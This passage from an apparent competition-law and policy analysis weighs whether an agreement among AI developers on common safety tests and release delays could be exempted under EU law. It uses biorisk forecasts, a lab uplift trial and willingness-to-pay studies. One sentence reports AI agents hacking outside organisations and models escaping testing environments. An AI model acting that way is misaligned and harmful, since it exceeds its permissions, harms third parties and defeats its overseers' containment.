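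Individual estimates also vary widely around the median. In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people a similar question. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and another quarter were at or above 1%, 200 times as much.

When answers vary this widely, the result depends heavily on the method of combining them. If three people answer 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, the average is 0.44%, the median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is 0.11%. The developers would need to choose a method before seeing the answers, or an authority could fairly suspect them of picking the one that gave the largest benefit.

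A second SaferAI study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), found the same difficulty with cyberattacks, even though analysts have far more incidents to work from. The researchers modelled nine types of attack and asked nine specialists about one of them. The specialists disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. They also disagreed more about more advanced AI abilities, which matter most for new models.

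Murray and colleagues also had AI models play specialists. These simulated experts gave lower estimates of the total risk and were more confident in them. Developers should probably avoid the technique in a competition case, since they would be relying on products like their own as expert witnesses. The team also advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet, and an authority would quote that advice.

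### A trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can test the laboratory step directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and divided them into two groups at random. Both groups could search the internet. One could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 the participants worked, without a teacher, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus they tried to produce was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.)

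Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI users got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

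According to Parry and colleagues, the median forecaster had predicted that 27% of the AI group would succeed, far more than actually did. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large epidemic, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This is a problem for the five developers, because an authority could cite the trial to argue that if models barely help beginners, safeguards that block the help prevent very little. The developers could reply that the models in the trial are now more than a year old, that the participants were slow to learn how to use them, and that a trained biologist might gain more than a beginner. The forecasters also considered the possibility of better models. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5%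 of the others, they raised their estimate of the risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Hong's team compared AI with no AI, but to support the exemption, the developers need to compare models released before their agreement with models released after it, under the safeguards that ordinary users face. The trial would need three groups: one with only the internet, one with the old models and one with the new models. Each group would need about 250 people for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 13% to 6.6%.

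Such a trial would also be slow. A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, put the cost at $1.9 million and noted that four frontier models came out while the trial was running. The developers could afford that, but every result would describe models that customers had already replaced. The same post suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that companies use before each release can be trusted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred specialists under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict what happens in the real world.

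### How far to trust these numbers

Forecasters tend to give lower probabilities than specialists. In the 2022 tournament discussed in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, superforecasters generally rated biological catastrophe as less likely than biorisk experts did. Superforecasters also predicted the laboratory trial more accurately. Their median forecasts were 8% success without AI and 16% with it, while those of the virologists, who know the work best, were 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so the ranking may not apply elsewhere, but an authority would have some reason to prefer the forecasters' lower figures.

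They underestimated the pace of AI. Most participants in the 2025 study thought no model would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025. People who overestimate how much a given model helps and underestimate how soon a better one will arrive can end up with an estimate that is too high or too low.

Nobody can check the forecasts of the epidemic itself. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* notes that overconfidence depends on how often people learn whether they were right, and that weather forecasters, who learn daily, are well calibrated. It rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% a year and another at 0.03%. The chance of a century without an epidemic would be 74% under the first forecast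 and 97% under the second, so even a century without one would be only weak evidence about which forecaster was right. A good record on elections and wars is some evidence of skill with rare disasters, but nobody knows how much.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests. Luca Righetti wrote the six-factor chain, co-authored the 2025 forecasting study and is a senior author of the laboratory trial. The Forecasting Research Institute helped survey the reviewers of his chain. This is normal in a small field and no sign of bad faith, but an authority shouldn't treat three similar figures as three separate confirmations. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk (2024)*, a sceptical review, called the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature". The trial has since answered part of that criticism, though its result fits the sceptical view.

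The Frontier Model Forum funded the laboratory study together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The Forum is the AI developers' industry body, and Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues disclose that they consulted both funders on parts of the design, and that each funder had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design.

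EU courts do not exclude evidence because an interested party paid for it. In the cement cartel litigation that led to *Aalborg Portland*, the lower court judged a document's value by its origin, the circumstances in which it was written, its intended reader, and whether its content was sound and reliable. The trial does well on the last point because the researchers registered their plan in advance, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. The result also weakens the developers' case for an exemption, and courts tend to believe evidence that hurts the side that paid for it. They would be more skeptical of a study that found a large benefit from the agreement, unless it used the same precautions.

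### What would have happened without the agreement

The studies so far compare a world in which AI helps attackers with one in which it doesn't, or in which precautions get in the way. The developers can claim a much smaller benefit, which is the difference between the world with their agreement and the counterfactual, the world in which they never signed it. In the counterfactual, they would still have legal duties and care about their reputations.

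The Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act, which the Commission published in July 2025, spells out the Act's duties on developers of the most capable models. Signatories must always assess the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also set in advance the level of risk they will accept, and they should not release a model that exceeds it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

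The Commission's 2023 guidelines say of environmental agreements that firms generally don't need to restrict competition to reach a concrete target that the law already sets for each of them. An authority would probably reason the same way about common tests. The developers might object that companies don't always obey the law, but they can hardly argue that they would have broken it without the agreement.

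The companies have a better argument where the law is vague or may not apply. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it doesn't, an agreement on how to contain models during tests would add more than an agreement on released models. A fixed pass mark might also add something, since the Act leaves each company considerable freedom to decide how much risk to accept.

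The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. They did this without a joint agreement. Carey notes that many developers already met many of the Act's documentation duties. The law and voluntary conduct therefore overlap, and an authority that deducted both in full from the agreement's estimated effect would count some safeguards twice.

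The developers could answer that voluntary safeguards will not last. Felstead argues that competitive pressure may drive labs into a race to the bottom, whatever they promise in public. If so, the agreement should be compared with the weaker safeguards that rivals would have ended up with, and it reduces risk more than a comparison with today's practice suggests. The argument is plausible, but the developers would be predicting their own behaviour and would benefit from a pessimistic prediction. Dated internal plans would be more convincing, especially if they showed that a firm had dropped a safeguard because a competitor did without it.

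Developers outside the agreement provide another comparison. Suppose testers could trick the members' models in 4.5% of attempts before the agreement and 0.3% after it, while the rate for other developers fell from 6% to 2% over the same period. If the members' rate would also have fallen by two-thirds without the agreement, it would have reached 1.5%, so the agreement accounts for 1.2 of the 4.2 percentage points by which it fell. This method can understate the benefit if outsiders copied the members' published tests, or if they started with less safe models, which are easier to improve.

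An attacker needs only one model that will help, and the easiest to use is often one that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards on their own computers. The specialists in the 2025 study lowered their estimate to 0.4% assuming that frontier models would not be downloadable. The five developers can't impose that condition on others, and their agreement might make matters slightly worse, because customers who don't want to wait three months may move to developers with weaker safeguards.

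Environmental agreements can also weaken firms' incentive to improve. Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel's *Can Collusion Promote Sustainable Consumption and Production?* (2017) models firms that first invest in greener products and then compete for customers who value them. The firms invest less when they set their investments together, partly because a firm can't win customers from a rival by making its product greener if the rival has agreed to do the same. In the model, investment in greener products rises if firms coordinate output or prices but keep competing on greenness, which is nearly the opposite of what most firms propose.

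The finding doesn't fully apply to AI. It depends on customers who choose greener products, and few people choose a chatbot because it refuses to help terrorists. Large companies and governments may care more, since they don't want bad publicity about their supplier. The agreement also sets only a minimum, so each developer is free to do better. But once every lab can say that it has passed the common test, a lab that goes further gets less credit for it. The 2021 car makers' case shows that this danger is real.

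### From 85 in 10,000 to 5

The calculation below starts from the specialists' predicted fall in risk, from 1.25% to 0.4%. The shares in the middle column are invented, and each applies to the amount remaining in the row above.

| Deduction | Share that remains | Cut in yearly risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | | 85 |
| DNA screening and other measures the five cannot take | 50% | 42.5 |
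| Safeguards that the AI Act and Code would bring anyway | 50% | 21.3 |
| Safeguards that each firm would adopt alone | 60% | 12.8 |
| Attackers who switch to other models | 50% | 6.4 |
| Weaker effort to exceed the common standard | 80% | 5.1 |

The developers could claim about 5 in 10,000, or 6% of the headline figure. None of the deductions is extreme, and an authority could defend harsher ones. Raising every share by a fifth would give 12.7 in 10,000, and lowering every share by a fifth would give 1.7. The starting point is also uncertain, because it describes a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza. If models help beginners no more than they seem to have done in the 2025 trial, there is almost no risk for the agreement to reduce.

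The developers don't have to prove that the cut is exactly 5, because the Court asks whether an appreciable advantage is sufficiently likely. They would do better to argue that the cut is probably at least 2 and show their calculation, so that the authority can substitute its own shares. Some shares are easier to support than others. Outside testers can measure how readily other models help an attacker, and the law's share can be estimated partly by reading the Act and the Code. Only the firms know what they would have done alone, and the best time to record it is before they start talking to each other. An authority would have reason to doubt any plan written later that made the agreement look necessary.

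## Willingness-to-pay studies and how authorities have received them

Suppose the five developers convince an authority that their tests cut the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack by about 5 in 10,000. Their customers still wait three months for each better model, and Article 101(3) requires that those customers' share of the benefit make up for the wait. To compare the lower risk with the delay, the authority needs a common unit, and economists generally use money. They estimate the most that customers would pay for the benefit and compare it with what the harm costs them. Probably the best-documented attempt to do this in a European competition case concerned chicken sold in Dutch supermarkets.

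### Three ways to find a price

The simplest method is a contingent valuation survey, in which researchers describe a product or policy and ask people the most they would pay for it. These surveys are quick, but respondents may never have thought about the subject before, and they don't have to pay the amount they state.

A choice experiment measures willingness to pay indirectly. Respondents choose between versions of a product that differ in several features, including price, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature is worth to them. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Valuing Sustainability?* gives a simplified example. One chicken lived for 40 days in a barn with 21 birds per square metre and costs €8 a kilo. Another lived for 45 days with 19 birds per square metre and costs €10 a kilo. Anyone who picks the second would evidently pay at least €2 more per kilo for the better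 conditions. A single choice shows only a lower or an upper limit on what a person would pay, so researchers ask many people to make many choices at different prices.

Economists can also study what people buy. If two packs differ only in an animal-welfare label and a shopper pays €2 more for the labelled one, the label is worth at least €2 to that shopper. This evidence is the most convincing because shoppers spend real money, but it exists only for things that are on sale, and products rarely differ in only one way. Researchers therefore sometimes combine methods. *Combining Stated and Revealed Preferences for Valuing Attributes Associated with Organic Chicken*, for example, uses both survey answers and actual purchases.

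### From a questionnaire to 68 cents

In February 2013 Dutch poultry producers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed on a new minimum standard, the "Chicken of Tomorrow", which was to replace ordinary chicken on supermarket shelves by 2020. The birds would live for 45 days instead of 40, with slightly more room, some straw or grain to peck at, and six hours of unbroken darkness instead of four. Supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought, so shoppers who wanted the cheaper, ordinary chicken would have had few other places to buy it. In January 2015 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) published its analysis of the agreement under the four exemption conditions, as an example for other firms.

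To estimate the benefits, Mulder, Zomer and colleagues surveyed 1,603 households from an online panel (*Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'*, 2014). People often imagine farms as nicer than they are, so respondents first read a short explanation of how chickens live and what harms them. They then answered direct questions about price before completing a choice experiment.

The experiment described each chicken by seven features. Four concerned the bird: its lifespan, its space, whether it could go outside, and whether it was certain to have been stunned at the slaughterhouse. Two concerned other people: how many Dutch consumers bought the same type, and whether animal welfare was handled through the free market, collective agreements or government regulation. The last was the price for 500 grams of fillet, between €4 and €12. The researchers wrote 90 questions and gave each household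 15 of them, which produced about 24,000 choices. Each question offered a choice of two chickens or neither, with a reminder to consider one's own budget.

To interpret the answers, the researchers assumed that shoppers give every option a score and choose the highest. Part of the score depends on the features and part is random. They then looked for the weights that best explained the choices:

score = constant + 0.007 × days + 0.625 if outdoors − 0.032 × birds per m² + 0.900 if surely stunned + 0.214 if many buy it + 0.201 if collective agreements + 0.161 if regulation − 0.284 × price

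In this kind of model, the chance of choosing an option is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same expression for all the options, including buying nothing, which scores zero. One question offered a €6 chicken that had lived indoors for 40 days and a €10 chicken that had lived for 60 days with access to the outdoors. With the chickens' other features included, the weights imply that about half of shoppers would buy the €10 chicken, a little under a quarter the €6 one, and the rest neither.

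Each euro figure is an attribute's weight divided by the weight on price. Access to the outdoors adds 0.625 to the score and each extra euro subtracts 0.284, so a price rise of 0.625/0.284, or €2.20, cancels the gain from outdoor access. By the same division, an extra day of life is worth 2.3 cents and one bird fewer per square metre is worth 11.2 cents. The Chicken of Tomorrow would have stayed indoors and been slaughtered in the same way as an ordinary chicken, but it would have lived five days longer and been kept with two fewer birds per square metre. Those improvements are worth 5 × 2.3 + 2 × 11.2, or about 34 cents for 500 grams and 68 cents a kilo.

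Mulder and colleagues added 14 cents a kilo for cleaner air but nothing for public health, although the agreement promised to reduce antibiotic use. Average use had already fallen from 37 daily doses per bird per year in 2009 to 14 in 2012, below the agreement's target of 17.

The new standard would cost €1.46 per kilo of fillet, more than the total of 82 cents that consumers were willing to pay. Peter van Horne, a poultry economist, calculated that it would add 22.2 cents to the cost of a kilo of live chicken. Only 16% of that weight becomes fillet, and the calculation assigned the whole extra cost to the fillet that supermarkets sell. ACM concluded that consumers would be worse off, and that the agreement therefore appeared to fail the first condition for an exemption and could not meet the second.

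### How firm the result was

The same households gave quite different values depending on the method.

| How the researchers valued animal welfare | Welfare benefit, € per kg | Benefit minus cost, € per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Choice experiment, "neither" allowed | 0.68 | −0.64 |
| Choice experiment, forced choice | 0.92 | −0.40 |
| Direct question, all answers | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| Direct question, answers of zero left out | 0.77 | −0.55 |

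The highest value is nearly four times the lowest, which makes a single figure hard to rely on. But the agreement fails under every estimate, so ACM didn't have to decide which method was right. The five developers would be in a strong position if their own agreement passed under every estimate.

The result depended more on one assumption than on the method. Respondents valued collective agreements on animal welfare at 71 cents per 500 grams more than leaving the matter to the market. The researchers did not count this amount as a benefit of the Chicken of Tomorrow, because they assumed that the law and the existing checks would apply as before. If they had described ordinary chicken as left to the market and the new chicken as covered by a collective agreement, the benefits would have been about €2.24 a kilo, well above the cost. Their assumption was reasonable, since Dutch poultry farmers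 already had to meet legal minimum standards.

The cost figure was also disputed. In Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*, a report in the Dutch poultry press, Van Horne objected that he had calculated the supermarkets' extra cost, which they would not necessarily pass on in full. On ACM's own benefit figure, customers would have gained if supermarkets had passed on less than about 56% of that cost. Van Horne also thought it wrong to assign the whole cost to fillet. Spread over the slaughtered bird, it would be about a third of a euro per kilo, although respondents had priced only fillet.

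Members of the Dutch parliament asked whether willingness to pay adequately reflected the public interest. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the government replied that ACM had used willingness to pay for animal welfare and a different method for the environment.

When ACM returned to the subject in 2020, virtually all the chicken in Dutch supermarkets came from animals that had lived better than the 2013 agreement required. ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en kip van morgen* attributes the change to firms and independent campaigners, acting without an exemption, and adds that consumers do pay more for higher levels of welfare. This supports ACM's decision, because it suggests that the agreement was unnecessary. It also casts some doubt on surveys as a guide to what the market will support, since the 2014 survey evidence indicated that the average shopper would not cover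 the cost of even five extra days of life.

### Prices for benefits that nobody buys

ACM had faced a similar problem in 2013. As part of a national energy agreement, electricity companies wanted to close five coal-fired power stations from the 1980s early. The reduced capacity would have raised electricity prices, but the Dutch would have had cleaner air. ACM analysed the plan at the companies' request, using information from their trade association and limited research of its own.

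Nobody surveyed electricity customers about what they would pay to reduce sulphur emissions, and *Competition law and environmental protection* (Kloosterhuis and Mulder, 2015) instead applied shadow prices to the plan. A shadow price is an official or expert estimate of the value of avoiding a kilo of pollution, used where no market sets a price. Analysts multiply it by the number of kilos avoided and compare the total with what customers lose.

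The chicken study's 14 cents for cleaner air came from the same method. Mulder and colleagues used about €13 for a kilo of ammonia and €45 for a kilo of fine particles. The ammonia price reflected prevention costs, or the cost of meeting the government's target, while the particle price reflected damage to health, nature, crops and buildings. When they used prevention costs for both, the benefit fell from 14 cents to 6.

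A further difficulty with carbon dioxide is that power stations in the EU need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the total number of allowances is fixed in advance. If one firm emits less, it frees allowances for others, so total emissions stay the same unless governments withdraw the spare allowances. The Commission's 2023 guidelines call this a waterbed effect. Attackers switching to another developer's model would have much the same effect.

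ACM concluded that the coal plan harmed consumers on balance and offered too few environmental benefits. Critics replied that ACM should have judged the whole energy agreement and that the benefits were much larger than it had allowed. In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market*, a member of ACM's board answered that ACM had asked only whether the people who would pay more for electricity got enough in return. It had not done an extensive social cost-benefit analysis or taken a view on whether closing the plants was desirable for society.

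The method can also support an agreement. Dutch electricity and gas grid operators later planned to use a common price per tonne of CO2 when making decisions. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Dutch regulator actively facilitating sustainability developments* (2022), the benefits would always outweigh the costs if that price were no higher than the official shadow price, because the operators would never spend more to save a tonne than the saving was worth. AI developers could copy this design by limiting the length of any delay according to its expected benefit. They would first need an accepted price for a unit of AI risk and a way to measure that risk.

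The Commission put a monetary value on pollution as early as 1999, when it exempted an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. Buyers would pay more for a machine but soon recover the difference through lower electricity bills, which was enough to satisfy the second condition. The Commission also estimated the damage avoided through lower carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide emissions, and said these gains would give consumers a fair share "even if no benefits accrued to individual purchasers of machines".

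Developers will want to quote that sentence, but the Commission has since retreated from it. The EU's contribution to the OECD's *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement* (2023) calls it a passing remark and says the Commission would now count such gains only if the people who benefit clearly overlap with the customers. It adds that competition authorities have neither the expertise nor the "democratic mandate" to weigh benefits for society as a whole.

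### The Commission's guidance on each kind of benefit

The 2023 guidelines sort consumer benefits into three kinds, and willingness to pay matters mainly for one of them.

Use value is what customers get from the product itself, such as better-tasting vegetables or a lower electricity bill. Firms can usually prove it with ordinary evidence about quality and cost. Tests against biological misuse have little use value for most people, and negative use value for a biology student whose harmless question the model refuses to answer. An agreement on preventing AI agents from deleting customers' files would have far more use value.

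Non-use value is what customers would pay for the sake of others. The European Commission gives the examples of washing liquid that contaminates water less and furniture made from sustainably grown wood. The liquid cleans no better, but some people willingly pay more for it, and the Commission treats that as a benefit to them, economically no different from higher quality. The Commission accepts customer surveys as one way to measure non-use value. Firms need not show that every customer would pay, because the assessment can rest on the overall effect on customers in the market.

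Some customers would refuse to pay for collective benefits such as cleaner air in the shop, perhaps because one person's purchase makes no noticeable difference, but they receive those benefits anyway. Protection from a pandemic is mainly a collective benefit, so the developers don't strictly need a survey to claim it, though one could help them show that their customers' share of the benefit outweighs the wait.

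The Commission's warnings mainly concern surveys. The preferences people state may be stronger or weaker than those their purchases show, especially when the questions are hypothetical. A survey should therefore provide suitable context and account for social norms, consumers' knowledge and habits, and their expectations of what others will do. Firms must produce evidence of customers' actual preferences and should avoid "projecting their own preferences onto consumers". This warning is relevant to AI safety because people who work at frontier labs probably think about engineered pandemics more than their subscribers do.

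A survey showing that customers would gladly pay for safer models can also weaken the case for an agreement. A single developer could then sell such models without cooperating with its rivals, and the third condition requires that the restriction be indispensable. The Commission says that demand for sustainable products generally makes cooperation unnecessary, but that firms may still need an agreement if the first to move would bear costs that benefit its competitors, or if only a joint effort would reach the necessary scale. ACM was sceptical that supermarkets needed an agreement on chicken because they were already competing on animal welfare. Kluwer Competition Law Blog criticised this reasoning as unconvincing, since organic chicken appeals to a small group of less price-sensitive shoppers, and demand for it is weak evidence about demand for the cheap chicken on which supermarkets compete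 on price.

### Informed customers and future customers

ACM informed its respondents before questioning them, and some scholars would go much further. The economist Roman Inderst and the lawyer Stefan Thomas propose that authorities should measure more than what customers would pay today with their current knowledge. An authority could also ask what customers would pay if they knew the facts and had time to think about them, and what future customers would pay if there is good reason to expect tastes to change.

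The case for using informed preferences is strong where a benefit is little known. According to the blog post on ACM's decision, competition policy would otherwise permit cooperation on famous problems and forbid equally worthwhile cooperation on problems that few consumers have noticed. Dutch shoppers had heard of battery farming, but the misuse of AI models in biology is not a famous problem, and most subscribers don't know what their chatbot's safeguards block.

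The case for counting future preferences rests partly on social norms. In a paper that reuses ACM's chicken data, Inderst and co-authors argue that an agreement can create a norm by moving the market towards more sustainable products, which leads other consumers to adjust their behaviour and makes the whole group willing to pay more. ACM's respondents offered 75 cents more per 500 grams for chicken that many other people also bought, which shows at least that the value of a purchase can depend on what others do.

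It is a little circular to justify an agreement by preferences that the agreement itself creates. Almost any cartel could claim that customers would come to like having less choice. The Dutch experience after 2014 shows that norms can shift quickly, as Inderst and Thomas would expect, but also that they can shift without an agreement. It would be safer for an authority to count future preferences only when an existing trend supports them, such as a steady rise in what younger customers pay. Under the guidelines, it would also have to discount later benefits.

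Informed preferences also have a weakness, because they can depend on how the information is written. In an American study of slow-growing chicken, Lusk (2018) found that consumers' willingness to pay depended on the information they received. Slow growth generally mattered less to them than other labels, except to those who had read material in its favour. Without that material, consumers did not generally associate slow growth with animal welfare. Only 1.2% of respondents said they had ever bought such a chicken.

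The developers could raise the survey's estimate of their agreement's value by describing a pandemic vividly, and an opponent could lower it by describing a cancer treatment that a delayed model might have found. Both descriptions might be accurate. The developers would do better to agree on the survey text with the authority beforehand, or to divide respondents at random between several versions and report every result.

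### Stated answers and real payments

ACM's own figures give reason to doubt survey answers about willingness to pay. The Dutch animal protection society awards one star to chicken from birds that live longer and have a covered outdoor area. According to Mulder (2015), consumers said they would pay about €6 more per 500 grams for this chicken, supermarkets charged about €2 more, and its market share was still low. If the stated figure were right, most shoppers who knew the label would have regularly passed up chicken that cost less than they were willing to pay.

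ACM's explanation was that the market had failed to convey the advantages of this chicken to shoppers, and it saw an opportunity for firms to do better. Another possible explanation is that people overstate in surveys what they would pay in shops. Mulder and colleagues accepted that such bias was possible but argued that it should affect all the chickens equally, so the differences between them would still be valid. That holds if respondents add the same amount to every answer. If they overstate everything threefold, they also overstate the differences threefold, and the 68 cents would really be about 23.

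This hardly mattered for ACM, which found that even the inflated benefit was smaller than the cost. The same bias is damaging for firms that must prove a benefit, because an authority can accept the survey and still say that the real figure is probably lower. The developers would need to show a benefit well above the cost, or provide some evidence from actual payments.

A good survey also can't show that the benefit exists. Experts told ACM that the Chicken of Tomorrow would have as many movement problems and wounds as an ordinary chicken, or slightly fewer. The experiment still measured what consumers would pay for the five extra days and the additional space, whether or not they helped the birds. Likewise, subscribers might value the label "passed the common safety test" at several euros a month because they trust it. If the test catches nothing, the developers have measured only that trust,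 and they still have to make the benefit verifiable as the Commission requires.

### Asking the buyers of AI services

Choice experiments suit AI subscriptions quite well, since customers already compare plans by price and features. They could also value both the benefit of common tests and the harm, a three-month wait, in euros. ACM didn't need to convert the harm in the Chicken of Tomorrow case, because it was mostly a higher price.

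Suppose that respondents choose between subscriptions that differ in monthly price, in how many months the model lags behind the newest one available, and in whether it has passed a common safety test. The analysis gives the following weights, which are invented:

- −0.10 for each euro of monthly price
- −0.12 for each month of lag
- +0.25 if the model has passed the test

Customers would then pay €2.50 a month (0.25/0.10) for the test and €3.60 a month (3 × 0.12/0.10) to avoid the three-month lag. They lose a net €1.10 a month, so the agreement fails on this evidence.

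However, the experiment leaves out what other subscribers use, and one subscriber's choice of a tested model does almost nothing to prevent a pandemic if everybody else uses untested ones. ACM's study included the number of other buyers for a similar reason. If the developers added a feature saying that all the leading models pass the test, and respondents gave it a weight of 0.15, the benefit would rise by between €1.50 and €4.00 and exceed the cost. But the feature would have to be true, and if a capable sixth developer stayed outside the agreement, respondents would be valuing more safety than the five could deliver.

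Other parts of the method transfer less easily. Many people use AI models free of charge, and someone who has never paid for a service may reject any price at all, which reflects their attitude to paying more than their view of safety. Researchers could instead ask how many free messages a day such users would give up for greater safety. Companies also count as consumers under Article 101(3), and a household questionnaire won't suit a bank that buys AI for 10,000 employees. Its contracts could be used instead, if they show what it has paid for extra security or for a guarantee that a model has passed outside tests.

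Real purchases could be used to check the survey results. Developers often sell an older model alongside a new one, so they could measure how many customers stay with a thoroughly tested version when a newer, less tested one costs the same. Some customers would stay out of habit or to avoid rewriting their software, so the figures would need careful interpretation, but they would still be harder to dismiss than answers to hypothetical questions.

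Surveys work best for features people can picture, such as a shorter wait or fewer refusals, and worst for the size of the risk itself, partly because respondents tend to give similar answers for very different small probabilities.

The developers must also avoid counting the same benefit twice. The Commission lets firms combine use value, non-use value and collective benefits, but a subscriber who offers €2.50 for tested models may already be valuing the lower risk of a pandemic for herself and her family. If the developers then add the value of lower pandemic risk as a collective benefit, they count that benefit twice. ACM's economists avoided this in their analysis of chicken. Their price for fine particles already included damage to human health, so they considered only antibiotics under public health.

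## Putting a money value on a slightly lower chance of disaster

Because surveys are a poor guide to the value of a very small cut in risk, the developers could turn to the method that governments use to decide whether a crash barrier or an air-quality rule is worth its cost. Governments estimate how many deaths the measure should prevent on average and multiply that number by a standard sum per death. For the five developers' agreement, the calculation is:

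yearly benefit = cut in yearly risk × deaths if the disaster happens × value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay €40 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the group would pay €4 million and could expect one fewer death.

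### Twenty expected deaths

Suppose the common tests under Agreement A are expected to lower the yearly risk of a disaster by 2 in 10,000, and the disaster would kill 100,000 people in the EU. The death toll, like the other inputs here, is invented. The agreement then prevents an average of 0.0002 × 100,000 = 20 deaths a year. At €4 million per death avoided, that is worth €80 million a year, or about €0.18 for each of the EU's 450 million residents. If the delayed releases cost customers €200 million a year, the agreement does more harm than good.

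If the disaster would kill a million people instead, and the tests, the delay and the cut in risk stay the same, the benefit is €800 million, four times the loss. The agreement breaks even at a death toll of 250,000.

The developers' test records contain almost nothing about the death toll, which depends on the pathogen, the speed of vaccine development and how governments respond. Righetti's central figure was 2.5 million deaths worldwide. If Europeans died in proportion to their numbers, the EU would lose about 140,000 people. But deaths in an epidemic aren't spread evenly. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States and a little over 7 million worldwide. The United States has about 4% of the world's population but had nearly a fifth of those deaths. If the EU had the same share of the 2.5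 million deaths, it would lose almost half a million people, enough to reverse the result.

The €200 million figure is just as uncertain. In the hypothetical choice experiment, customers would have paid €3.60 a month to avoid the three-month lag. At that rate, 20 million paying subscribers would lose €864 million a year, which is more than the benefit even if the disaster would kill a million people.

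The developers must also show that customers get a fair share of the benefit. If a third of EU residents use the five developers' models, those customers receive about €27 million of the €80 million. If the disaster would kill a million people, their share is €267 million, which still exceeds a loss of €200 million.

### Where the €4 million comes from

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from surveys or from people's actual choices, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay, according to the OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*.

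There appears to be no official figure that EU competition authorities must use. The Commission's 2019 handbook on the external costs of transport put the cost of a road death at about €3.3 million in 2016 prices, so €4 million is roughly that figure after inflation. The OECD's new *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a figure about twice as high, $8.4 million for the EU in 2022 dollars, or some €8 million. The OECD's previous study, from 2012, would give only $5.1 million after adjustment for inflation and income growth. The increase comes partly from newer data, the inclusion of studies of actual behaviour, and the use of the mean instead of the median.

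At €8 million per death, the benefit in the first example doubles to €160 million, still short of the €200 million cost. The agreement would break even at €10 million per death. The value per death can therefore matter in a close case, but the death toll matters more, because reasonable estimates of it differ by a factor of ten or more.

The developers could also argue over whether the value of preventing a death should vary between member states. The OECD normally recommends a different value for each country, in proportion to income, which would make preventing a death worth more in Luxembourg ($19.2 million) than in Bulgaria. For common policies in a group such as the EU, it accepts a single value, and its EU figure, which gives every member state equal weight, is $8.7 million. A single value suits Article 101(3) better, since an authority would find it awkward to explain why a safety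 agreement was worth having in one member state and not in another. The OECD also advises against raising the value for particular causes of death, so a developer could not easily claim a higher value for pandemic deaths because pandemics are frightening.

### Five euros each

Now suppose the developers instead survey a representative sample of Europeans, who read about the agreement and say they would pay an average of €5 a year for it. Across 450 million residents, this comes to €2.25 billion, about 28 times the €80 million from the formula.

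The agreement lowers each resident's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 22.5 million. A person who pays €5 for that, and treats other risks the same way, values a statistical life at €112.5 million. That person should also pay €1,125 for the 1 in 100,000 reduction valued at €40 above, which hardly anyone would do.

The most likely explanation is that people barely respond to the size of a very small risk, which economists call scope insensitivity. In theory, someone who would pay €5 for a tiny cut in risk should pay close to €50 for a cut ten times as large. Hammitt and Graham (1997), in *Valuation of Risks to Human Health Insensitivity to Magnitude?*, reported on two telephone surveys of about 1,000 Americans each. Interviewers asked what people would pay for lower risks from car accidents, contaminated food and blood transfusions, and quoted different cuts to different groups. For food,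 the surveys found no difference in what people would pay for two cuts, one ten times as large as the other.

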